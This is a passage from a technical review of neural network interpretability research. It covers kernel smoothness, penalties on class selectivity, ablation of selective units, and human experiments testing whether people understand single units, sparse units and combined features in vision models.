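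Other researchers measure whether neighbouring weights are similar. *Hyper-Convolution Networks for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2021) calculates how sharply the weights bend from one position to the next, and links smoother kernels to a smaller gap between performance on training and test images. Feinman and Lake (2019), in *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks*, turned smoothness into a penalty. They trained a network 20 times, calculated how its kernel weights varied together, and used the resulting covariance matrix Σ to train a new network on other images:

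penalty = λ × wᵀΣ⁻¹w

Here w is the list of weights in a kernel. If two neighbouring weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is 1.1λ for the weights (1, 1) and 10λ for (1, −1), whereas an ordinary L2 penalty is 2λ for both. The new penalty therefore favours smooth kernels, including the round ones that the speckle rule rejects. Feinman and Lake evaluated it by accuracy with few training images, and it did better than the L2 penalty.

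Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2018) did make a claim about interpretability in *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on small patches of photographs with three penalties on its weights. After looking at the learned filters, they judged that only the elastic net penalty gave each filter a visible concept, such as a colour or an edge. They then sorted the filters by kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. They classed filters with kurtosis above 5 as edge filters and those below 2 as colour filters.

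A test on traffic signs supports this division. When the researchers used only the edge filters to recognise the signs, accuracy stayed steady as they removed colour from the images, so these filters depend little on colour. But the claim that each filter has a clear concept rests on the researchers' own impression. The study did collect human ratings, but these were of image quality and tested a different application of the filters.

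A stricter standard is to know in advance what each kernel is for. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with a network whose weights carry out a known method for analysing textures using wavelets, which are short wave patterns with a chosen frequency and direction. They then fine-tune the network while limiting how far the weights can move from their starting values. They check whether the trained filters still resemble wavelets, but treat this as necessary, not sufficient, for an interpretation. The kernels have a meaning because they are part of a known calculation, and neither a speckle rate nor an entropy score can show which calculation a kernel belongs to.

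### Does a structured kernel detect something meaningful?

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly the first layer's kernels respond to each spatial frequency. The profiles of trained networks were very similar to one another, peaked at intermediate frequencies, and differed greatly from those of the random starting weights. A natural explanation is that intermediate frequencies are the most useful for recognising objects.

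Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation by training networks on random labels, which left no real categories to learn. The profiles were almost the same as with the true labels, with correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values also barely changed the accuracy of deep networks, because the later layers compensated. Chowers and Weiss attribute the common profile to the statistics of image patches and the way gradient descent works. Their results cover only the first layer, but they show that kernels can develop an orderly structure without learning anything about the labeled categories.

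In some networks, the shape of a single kernel is also a poor guide to what the network detects. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper froze all the spatial kernels (those larger than 1×1) at random values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, four of the networks lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. In these networks, a 1×1 layer follows the spatial kernels and adds their outputs in learned proportions. When no other operation comes between the two layers, adding the outputs gives the same result as adding the kernels, so the network can combine random kernels into an edge detector that a speckle test on the individual kernels would miss.

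Kernel shape can still matter. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) used only 16 fixed kernels, combined in learned proportions, and found that edge kernels gave better results than random ones. ResNet-18, where Miličević and Grbić measured the speckle rate, also depends on learned kernels. It has no 1×1 layers of this kind after its spatial kernels, and in Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments it lost at least 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet when its kernels stayed random. It is therefore reasonable to look for noise-like kernels in ResNet-18, but the speckle rule would count many useful kernels as noise-like.

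## Training for and against selectivity, and intervening on selective units

Kernel shapes and selectivity scores describe filters, but they do not show whether selectivity helps or harms a network's performance. Researchers have investigated this by training networks with a penalty that raises or lowers selectivity, and by silencing or altering selective units in trained networks. Most of these experiments measure the network's performance, so they can show whether selective units matter to the output but not whether people understand those units better.

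### A penalty on class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos put the class selectivity index directly into the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average index

They average the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that deeper layers do not count for more just because they have more units. They exempt the output layer because its units must be class-selective. A positive α raises selectivity, a negative α lowers it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

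They tested ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet-20 and a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts, so chance differences between networks largely average out. The table gives the results of lowering selectivity.

| Network and training images | Average index, ordinary | Average index, lowered | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
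|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

A unit with an index of 0.22 responds about 1.6 times as strongly to its top class as to the others, while at 0.01 the ratio is 1.02. ResNet-20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its typical unit responded almost equally to every class. In ResNet-18, moderately reducing selectivity raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, and accuracy fell below its ordinary level only when the average index dropped under about 0.10.

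The effect also depended on the layer. Lowering selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet-20's. Lowering it in only the last three layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and reduced ResNet-20's.

### Did selectivity move into combinations of units?

A network could lower the selectivity index of its individual units without losing any selectivity overall. When Bau and colleagues rotated the filters of AlexNet, the concepts became mixed across units, but the information was still there. If the penalty caused a similar rotation, the selectivity would remain in weighted sums of several units.

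Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty only rotated the units. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units in one network that correlate best with weighted sums in another. Rotating the units does not affect the result. As a baseline, they measured the distance between networks that had the same negative α but different random starts. If the penalty only rotated the units, penalised networks should be no further from ordinary networks than from each other. They were further from ordinary networks at every setting except the weakest in ResNet-18, and this distance grew with the strength of the penalty.

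The CCA result means that the penalty did more than rotate the units, but it does not show that selectivity fell. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest average selectivity index, then measured the index of the rotated activations on new images. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity the search recovered, so selectivity had also fallen in combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search recovered similar amounts at every strength, so the penalty may have hidden some selectivity in combinations of units there instead of removing it.

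A network can also lower the index by raising a unit's bias, and the next layer can subtract the added amount. The two checks do not fully rule this out, because a higher bias also stops the ReLU from cutting off low values, which changes the activations in ways that a rotation cannot undo. But Leavitt and Morcos found that precision fell too. Precision depends only on how a unit ranks images, so higher biases are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

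### Raising selectivity

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest regularization weights tested. ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25% at a weight of α = 5.

The penalty could have caused the collapse in accuracy by producing dead units, which never activate. In ResNet-20, a larger α produced more dead units, which in effect made the network smaller. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, so training can still adjust an inactive unit. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed.

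Another possibility was that units had become silent on most images, since a unit that responds weakly to a few images of one class has a very high index. At α = 0.7, however, ResNet-20 had lost 5 points of accuracy while most of its units still responded to over 80% of the images. This control is weaker than it looks because any activation above zero counts as a response, so a unit could count as responding to nearly every image while being close to silent on most of them.

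At larger values of α, the index and precision stopped rising together in ResNet-20. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this happened because some units had become nearly silent. They give the example of a unit that responds only to ten images of cats, which has an index of 1. They measured precision on the 1,000 most activating images, and 990 of those would not activate this unit at all, so its precision would be only 0.11. If they are right, training raised the index, which the loss rewarded, without making the units better detectors of a class.

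### From accuracy to interpretability

The harm in the title *Selectivity considered harmful* is harm to accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos neither asked people to interpret units nor compared units with labelled concepts. Their more selective networks could have been easier to understand. Someone who needs to understand a network might accept a small loss of accuracy in return.

The results weaken one reason for studying selective units. If a network can classify images just as well with far less class selectivity, an explanation based on its most selective units may leave out much of how it classifies them.

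These results also concern only class selectivity. A perfect fur detector has an index of 0.50 on CIFAR-10, far above the ordinary average of 0.22, so a penalty against class selectivity would discourage it even though people could easily describe it. The penalty would not discourage a vertical-edge detector that responds equally often in every class. The Hebbian penalty's accuracy gains do not contradict these results, because its selectivity measure, HAF, ignores classes.

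These networks have the same architecture and training images but differ in selectivity, so human tests of their units could provide the missing trial-level evidence for using the selectivity index as a proxy for interpretability.

### Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

The best level of selectivity also depends on the measure of performance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. Lower selectivity raised ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by up to 4 percentage points.

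Some of that gain could reflect better accuracy on clean images, so they divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, lower selectivity helped with 12 of 15 corruption types on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10.

The opposite was true of adversarial attacks, which succeeded more often against networks with lower selectivity. Small changes to the input also changed those networks' outputs more. Designers concerned about deliberate attacks therefore have a reason to want more selectivity, whether or not it makes the units easier to interpret.

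### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why ordinary training produces so much class selectivity if networks can do without most of it. They tracked the class selectivity index while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The index rose sharply during the first pass through the images, then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

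They then used a strong penalty (α = −20) to suppress selectivity in the early and middle layers. When they applied it from the start, the network remained less accurate throughout training. When they waited until after the first pass, it did almost as well as an ordinary network. If they switched an early penalty off after a few passes, the network took more than 20 further passes to recover. Raising selectivity during the first few passes did not help.

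Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training, when the network's layers still behave almost linearly and the later layers can use class information directly from the earlier ones. Activations in the early and late layers were very similar at that stage, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism remains unknown.

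The penalty also may not have acted specifically on class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated their penalty on one batch of images at a time. If Ranadive and colleagues did the same with their batches of 256 images, a typical batch would include only about 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and nearly 200 of those class averages would come from a single image. The penalty would then discourage any unit from responding strongly to a few images, whatever their classes, which could be what harmed early training.

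Even so, their finding suggests that some selective units in a trained network's early and middle layers may be left over from a stage of training when they were useful. A correct description of such a unit therefore doesn't show that the finished network depends on it.

### The dispute over ablation

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time by setting their activations to zero, and measured each unit's importance by how much the loss on test images rose. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a filter's class selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating selective filters did no more damage than ablating others.

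Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing a single unit barely changes overall accuracy, but argued that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

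Both results can be true because a 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that out.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's conv5, silencing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Some large drops would occur by chance, because the study takes the worst result among 365 classes. Suppose silencing a unit changes whether the network is right on 5% of images, with as many gains as losses. The worst class would then typically lose about 5 points with the 200 test images per class that Zhou and colleagues used for scenes, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the drops above 10. Chance is a bigger concern for their ImageNet results, where each class had only 50 test images and the worst of 1,000 classes would lose about 10 points by chance.

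They also found that silencing more selective units tended to cause less damage overall but more damage to the worst-affected class. Units that matched a labelled concept well showed a weaker version of this pattern, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" or "wheel" is useful for several classes. The pattern is useful to someone who wants to know which answers a unit affects. Silencing a wheel unit, for example, mostly damaged classes in which wheels are an important part.

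Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit's removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. A small group of units can therefore be crucial to one class. But they chose the units by the effect of removing them, not by their selectivity, so the experiment does not show that the most selective units are the crucial ones.

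*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with AlexNet and VGG-19, studying mainly their fully connected layers. In AlexNet's fc6, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.43, and deleting some selective units even improved the network slightly. In the next layer, fc7, the correlation was only −0.09.

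Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 units in fc6 that were more selective than average and whose deletion lowered the overall loss. Deleting one of these units typically made the network worse on the unit's own category and better on the others. How they chose the units almost guarantees the improvement on the others, because deletion had to lower the overall loss and each category makes up only one thousandth of the images. The damage to the unit's own category is more informative, and it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results. But the effects were tiny, and Kanda and colleagues tested only the five images in each category that the networks handled best.

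When many units were deleted at once, leaving 1,000, the networks did best with a mixture of selective and less selective units and worse with only one kind. Removing all the selective units would therefore be a mistake, even though removing one can help.

### Why redundancy makes ablation hard to read

Suppose two units both detect beds, and the next layer needs only one of them to be active. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing, so each looks unimportant, but silencing both removes the network's ability to detect beds. A researcher who silenced only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that bed detection does not matter.

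This kind of redundancy does occur. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that several units can represent the same features, which helps a network withstand losing one of them. Some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. Morcos and colleagues note that dropout can encourage this redundancy, because a network that randomly loses units during training is less affected when several units carry the same information.

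Silencing larger groups of units can reveal effects that copies of a unit mask when it is silenced alone. Leavitt and Morcos point out that in the 2018 study that introduced KL selectivity, removing selective units one at a time also showed little benefit from them, but removing more and more of them suggested a benefit.

Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing. After permanent damage to the same region, the birds recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so the immediate effect overstated how much singing depended on the region. In language models, ablation can instead make a unit look less important than it is, because later components can partly make up for the loss of an attention head, a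 component that moves information between words.

The value used to replace a unit's activation also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation reduced the network's performance more than fixing it at zero, and they used zero in all their experiments. Studies that use different values may disagree for that reason alone.

Leavitt and Morcos designed their penalty to avoid these problems, since a network trained without selectivity can learn another solution during training. The penalty tests whether a network can learn the task without selective units. Because it produces a different network, it can't show whether an existing network uses the selective units it has, which is what ablation is meant to test and what someone trying to explain that network wants to know.

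### Units that respond to faces

Researchers have also looked for units that respond to broad categories, such as faces, bodies and scenes, partly because the human brain has regions that do the same. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied such units in networks that learn from images without class labels, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Silencing the units for one category impaired recognition selectively, and silencing different groups caused different deficits.

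*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) artificially activated selective units in a model that keeps units with similar functions close together. When the researchers drove 15% of its face-selective units towards their "face" response, the model identified a face in nearly every image, whatever the image showed. This is good evidence that the units can cause the model to answer "face", but weaker evidence about their normal role, because an ordinary image might never activate them in that way. The researchers also suppressed face-selective units and concluded that the model needs them to perceive faces.

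These results fit with those of Zhou and colleagues, since both show damage to particular categories. They are also compatible with the small or negative effects Morcos and colleagues found, because those came from silencing single units and averaging over all images.

Two units that count as "face-selective" may respond quite differently. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, examined 35 trained networks. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of five other kinds of image. They compared the average response of these units with that of the brain's face area, using 515 photographs and scans of eight people.

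Different people's responses had a median correlation of 0.98 after correction for measurement noise. The best network's correlation with the human face area was 0.32 lower. One mismatch was that the networks' face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. Testing with another standard set of images identified very different units, so whether a unit counts as "face-selective" depends heavily on the images used to test it.

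Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed all the category-selective units and predicted people's brain responses from the rest. The predictions were about as good as before, but predictions from the selective units alone were much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. That goes further than the experiment, which tested how well units predict brain responses, not how well the networks recognise images. Redundancy could also explain why removing the selective units made so little difference.

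### Selecting neurons by their response to radar noise

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) makes an unusually direct comparison between neurons that respond to something and neurons that affect the output. Here "speckle" means the grainy noise in radar images caused by interfering echoes from many small objects. It is unrelated to the speckle rate, which describes the shape of kernels. The model is a transformer, not a convolutional network. It divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them, and it learned to reconstruct hidden patches of radar images.

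Researchers created artificial scenes, added speckle, and looked for neurons that responded more to speckle than to similar patterns. They found 38, of which 36 still passed the test when most of the image was hidden. Nearly all 38 responded to the uneven distribution of brightness that speckle produces, even when the researchers rearranged those brightness values into a different spatial pattern, which made the neurons fairly easy to interpret.

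To test whether they mattered, Singh and Krishna ran the model on a clean and a noisy version of the same scene. During the noisy run, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from the clean run. They measured how well the reconstruction correlated with the true scene:

recovery = (restored correlation − noisy correlation) / (clean correlation − noisy correlation)

Restoring the 36 selective neurons gave a recovery of −2.5%, which means it made the reconstruction worse. A recovery of 100% would undo all the damage from the noise.

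They also chose 64 neurons in the first of the model's 12 fully connected blocks by estimating each neuron's effect on the reconstruction:

estimated effect = (clean activation − noisy activation) × change in correlation per unit of activation

Suppose noise raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.5, and the correlation falls by 0.1 for each unit of activation. Restoring the neuron should then raise the correlation by about 0.03. The researchers added up this estimate over all the patches, averaged it over one set of scenes, and tested the 64 highest-ranked neurons on new scenes. Restoring these neurons gave a recovery of 44.1%. None of them was among the 36 selective neurons.

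The main comparison is not quite fair because all 64 neurons were in the block where restoration worked best, while 33 of the 36 selective neurons were in later blocks. Singh and Krishna therefore ran another comparison in the later blocks with equal numbers of neurons. Neurons chosen by estimated effect recovered 18.8%, compared with −3.1% for those chosen by selectivity, a smaller but still large difference.

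Within the first block, the way of choosing neurons also mattered:

| 64 neurons in the first block, chosen by | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the reconstruction | 44.7% |
| Size of the change that noise causes | 29.1% |
| Chance (three random sets) | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The first figure differs slightly from 44.1% because it comes from another set of scenes. The neurons that noise changed most were far better choices than random ones, so a strong reaction to noise was of some use in choosing neurons. Selectivity is a narrower property, because it requires a neuron to respond more strongly to speckle than to other patterns.

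The researchers also tested whether any large change to these 64 neurons would help. When they inserted clean activations from a different scene, scaled to have the same size of effect on the block's output, recovery fell from 44.4% to −20.2%. The neurons evidently carried information about the scene itself. Even without noise, replacing their activations with averages made image reconstruction worse.

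To test whether restoring the 64 neurons worked indirectly, by correcting the selective neurons in later blocks, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 while holding the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values. The reconstruction kept 96.5% of its improvement, so most of the benefit did not depend on that correction.

The result is specific to the model and the task. In a second transformer, trained on ordinary photographs, restoration worked best in the third block instead of the first. When the researchers used the radar model to classify land cover, restoring the same 64 neurons gave no clear benefit. Even for reconstruction, smoothing the noisy image before giving it to the model recovered 47.6%, slightly more than restoring the 64 neurons, and smoothing does not require a clean copy.

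The researchers could describe and test the function of the speckle-selective neurons, but correcting those neurons did not improve the output. Discussions of interpretability often combine the claim that a neuron has an identifiable function with the claim that correcting it will improve the output, and this study separates them. Because it concerns a transformer's response to noise, it cannot show whether selective filters in a convolutional network are important or easy to understand.

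## Whether people understand sparse and selective units better

Silencing a unit can show that it affects a network's answers, but finding out whether people understand the unit requires testing people. Gale and colleagues asked volunteers to name what the images generated for a unit had in common. Most later experiments have asked people to predict how a unit will respond to new images, without having to describe the pattern in words. A few of these experiments are also relevant to whether sparse units, which are active on few images or in small parts of an image, are easier to understand.

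### The two-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the two-choice test for single units. On one side of the screen, a person sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other, nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, and one of them strongly activates the unit. The person tries to pick that one, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

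Suppose the unit responds to feathers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that the images that activate it most would probably show birds, which makes it hard to tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. If the nine images on the other side show trucks and the two new photographs show a duck and a bicycle, most people will correctly pick the duck, whether they think the unit detects feathers, beaks or sky. A correct answer therefore shows that a person can predict the unit's response to those two photographs, but not that they know what it detects.

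Borowski and colleagues tested units in GoogLeNet. In their first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials when the examples were photographs and in 82% when the examples were computer-generated images designed to activate the unit. Without any examples, people did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on convolutional networks did not do significantly better than others.

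Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with units picked because they looked especially interpretable. People did only slightly better on the hand-picked units, and the difference was not significant. The test may have been too easy to reveal a larger difference, since scores above 90% leave little room for improvement. The researchers had made it easy on purpose, to measure the maximum benefit of the examples.

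*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a harder version. People saw two copies of an image with different parts covered, and had to say which covering changed the unit's activation less. For a unit that responds to birds, they had to know which part of the bird matters. The study had 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. Zimmermann and colleagues report that generated images again helped, but no more than photographs did.

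### Nine networks and 767 units

Zimmermann and colleagues used the original test to compare seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ranging from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. For each network, they picked 84 units at random and collected 30 responses per unit. The whole study covered 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

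When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. People did worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no clear relation to how well people did.

The 80% comes from very easy questions. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the ImageNet training images by how strongly they activated a unit, drew the examples from the top 180, and used the next 20 as the correct answers. They then repeated the experiment for two networks, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on images with captions, keeping the same examples but offering answer choices with less extreme activations.

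| Difficulty | Where the correct photograph ranks among a unit's activations | Approximate rank out of 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | near the very top | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 13,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 65,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 195,000 |

Scores fell sharply at the medium level and continued to fall after that. They were close to chance even at the medium level when the examples were generated images. Units that scored high on the easy test did not necessarily score high on the harder ones.

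The researchers conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited. They considered whether the harder test was unfair, since weaker activations might come from a different pattern than the strongest ones. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of high values. But a unit that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another could also produce a smooth curve, so the plots do not rule out this possibility.

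The harder test also suits some units better than others. A perfect detector for one ImageNet class responds to only 0.1% of the images. An image at the 99th percentile of its activations would almost certainly not show that class, and the unit's response to it would have little to do with the unit's function, so a person could understand the unit completely and still have to guess. The easy test has the opposite problem because it uses only the strongest activations.

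Fatigue or inattention probably doesn't explain the fall. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had a computer take a similar test by choosing the photograph that looked most like one of the examples. The computer's accuracy also fell as the activations became less extreme.

### Do sparse units get higher scores?

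Scores varied considerably between units in the same network, so Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that could predict them. In an appendix, they tested the assumption, which underlies many selectivity metrics, that a unit that rarely fires responds to something specific and should therefore be easier for people to understand.

They measured sparseness in two ways, using the ImageNet validation images:

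- the share of positions in a unit's feature map where the activation is zero or negative, averaged over all images
- the share of images on which the entire feature map is zero or negative, so that the unit would be silent after a ReLU

The share of inactive positions had only a weak, non-significant relation to how well people did on a unit, and the share of silent images had no strong relation to it either.

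They also tested whether people find a unit easier to understand when its activation is concentrated in one place. For the convolutional networks, they measured the average local contrast of each unit's feature maps, or roughly how much neighbouring activations differ. Across the networks, the rank correlation between contrast and score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. With 84 units per network, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.21 5% of the time, so even the most extreme value is weak evidence of a link.

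These null results are the most direct human evidence on whether sparse filters are easier to understand, but they could have missed a weak link. Each unit's score comes from only 30 answers. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the measured score will typically fall between 73% and 87%. If the true scores of different units have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this noise would reduce a real correlation of 0.5 to about 0.4, so noise alone would not hide a strong link. Many units also scored well on the easy test, which leaves less variation for sparseness to explain.

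The measures also differ from HAF. A filter that is weakly active on every image and close to its maximum on 1% of them has an HAF of 0.01, which counts as extremely selective, but its share of silent images is zero. The share of silent images is much closer to Mehta and colleagues' selectivity measure, which counts images on which a filter's peak is almost zero. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against that measure than against HAF. Zimmermann and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could calculate HAF or the class selectivity index for the same units and compare them with people's scores.

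None of the nine networks was trained with a selectivity penalty, so this is only the equivalent of patient-level evidence. It gives no reason to expect that making filters activate less often will make them easier for people to understand, but a penalty might still help by changing their other properties.

### Answering by elimination

People can choose correctly in the two-choice test without knowing what a unit detects, and this flaw affects all these scores. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales, so that the images that activate it most show fish and the images that activate it least show dogs. A person can reject a new photograph of a dog just because it resembles the second group.

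Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tried to prevent this by matching the two sets of examples. They looked up the ImageNet categories of a unit's strongest images, then searched its 400 weakest images for pictures from the same categories. If they found too few, they moved up to broader categories. They report that the matching only partly solved the problem.

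In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), the same group (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues) measured how much the shortcut can help. They repeated trials from the 2023 study for two networks, but replaced each unit's strongest images with images from the exact middle of its ranking. People can learn almost nothing from these images about what the unit detects, so they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

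Raw scores from different networks are therefore not comparable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with ResNet-50 ahead of its baseline by 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 by about 26. Dividing each gain by the points available above the baseline instead gives about 57% for both networks (23 of 40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 for ViT-B/32). The control shows that the old comparison was unreliable, but it does not show which network is easier to understand.

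The flaw could also affect the comparison of sparse and less sparse units. If elimination works better for some units than for others, scores will differ for reasons unrelated to understanding, which could hide a real link with sparseness or create a false one. For example, a unit that responds to a single kind of animal has strong and weak images from obviously different categories, so people could score well without knowing whether it detects fur, ears or grass. A penalty that ties filters to classes might make elimination easier, so any future test of a selectivity penalty would have to rule out this advantage.

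### Single units and combinations of units

The 2024 study mainly tested whether people understand combinations of units better than single units. For each of 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG-16, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations. This method rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, here ten, each a fixed mixture of units. They then chose the pattern that was most often strongest in those 300 images and gave people two-choice tests on both the unit and the pattern.

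| Network and test | Single units | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better on the combinations than on single units in every experiment. Matching the categories widened the gap for ResNet-50, which suggests that the shortcut had made the difference look smaller. The combinations also affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the single units did, so the improvement did not come from choosing patterns that were clearer but unimportant to the network.

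People scored about the same on single units from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but they did better on combinations of units from ResNet-50 than on combinations from VGG-16. The patterns in ResNet-50 were also spread over more units. A test of single units can therefore underrate a network whose clearest features are spread across several units. A selectivity penalty might merely move such features into single units. People would then do better on single units, even if a researcher could have found equally clear features by combining units in a network trained without the penalty.

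Language models provide similar evidence. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), raters scored the interpretability of features and neurons from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the features significantly higher scores. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at once. But the raters were machine learning researchers recruited from an AI safety course's online community, and a high rating shows that a feature seems clear, not that people can predict its behavior.

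### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues avoided the shortcut by replacing the two-choice test with two tasks that have no wrong photograph to eliminate. They applied the tasks to six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large image collections. Of these four, CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone.

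The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model and tested its features instead of single units. They took one image from each of 559 broad categories and, for each image, chose the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For each feature, people saw a generated image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active.

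In the pointing task, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. If p is the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m is the share of pixels below the heatmap's average, then

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click scores 0.5 if it lands on a spot with average activation and 1 if it lands on the peak. For example, if 70% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher activation than 94% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.9.

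In the describing task, people wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description matches small image crops around the feature's peaks, as scored by a separate model that compares text with images. Descriptions paired with images of unrelated features average 0.19 on this scale. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as scored by a language model.

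The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the typical score for each model, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
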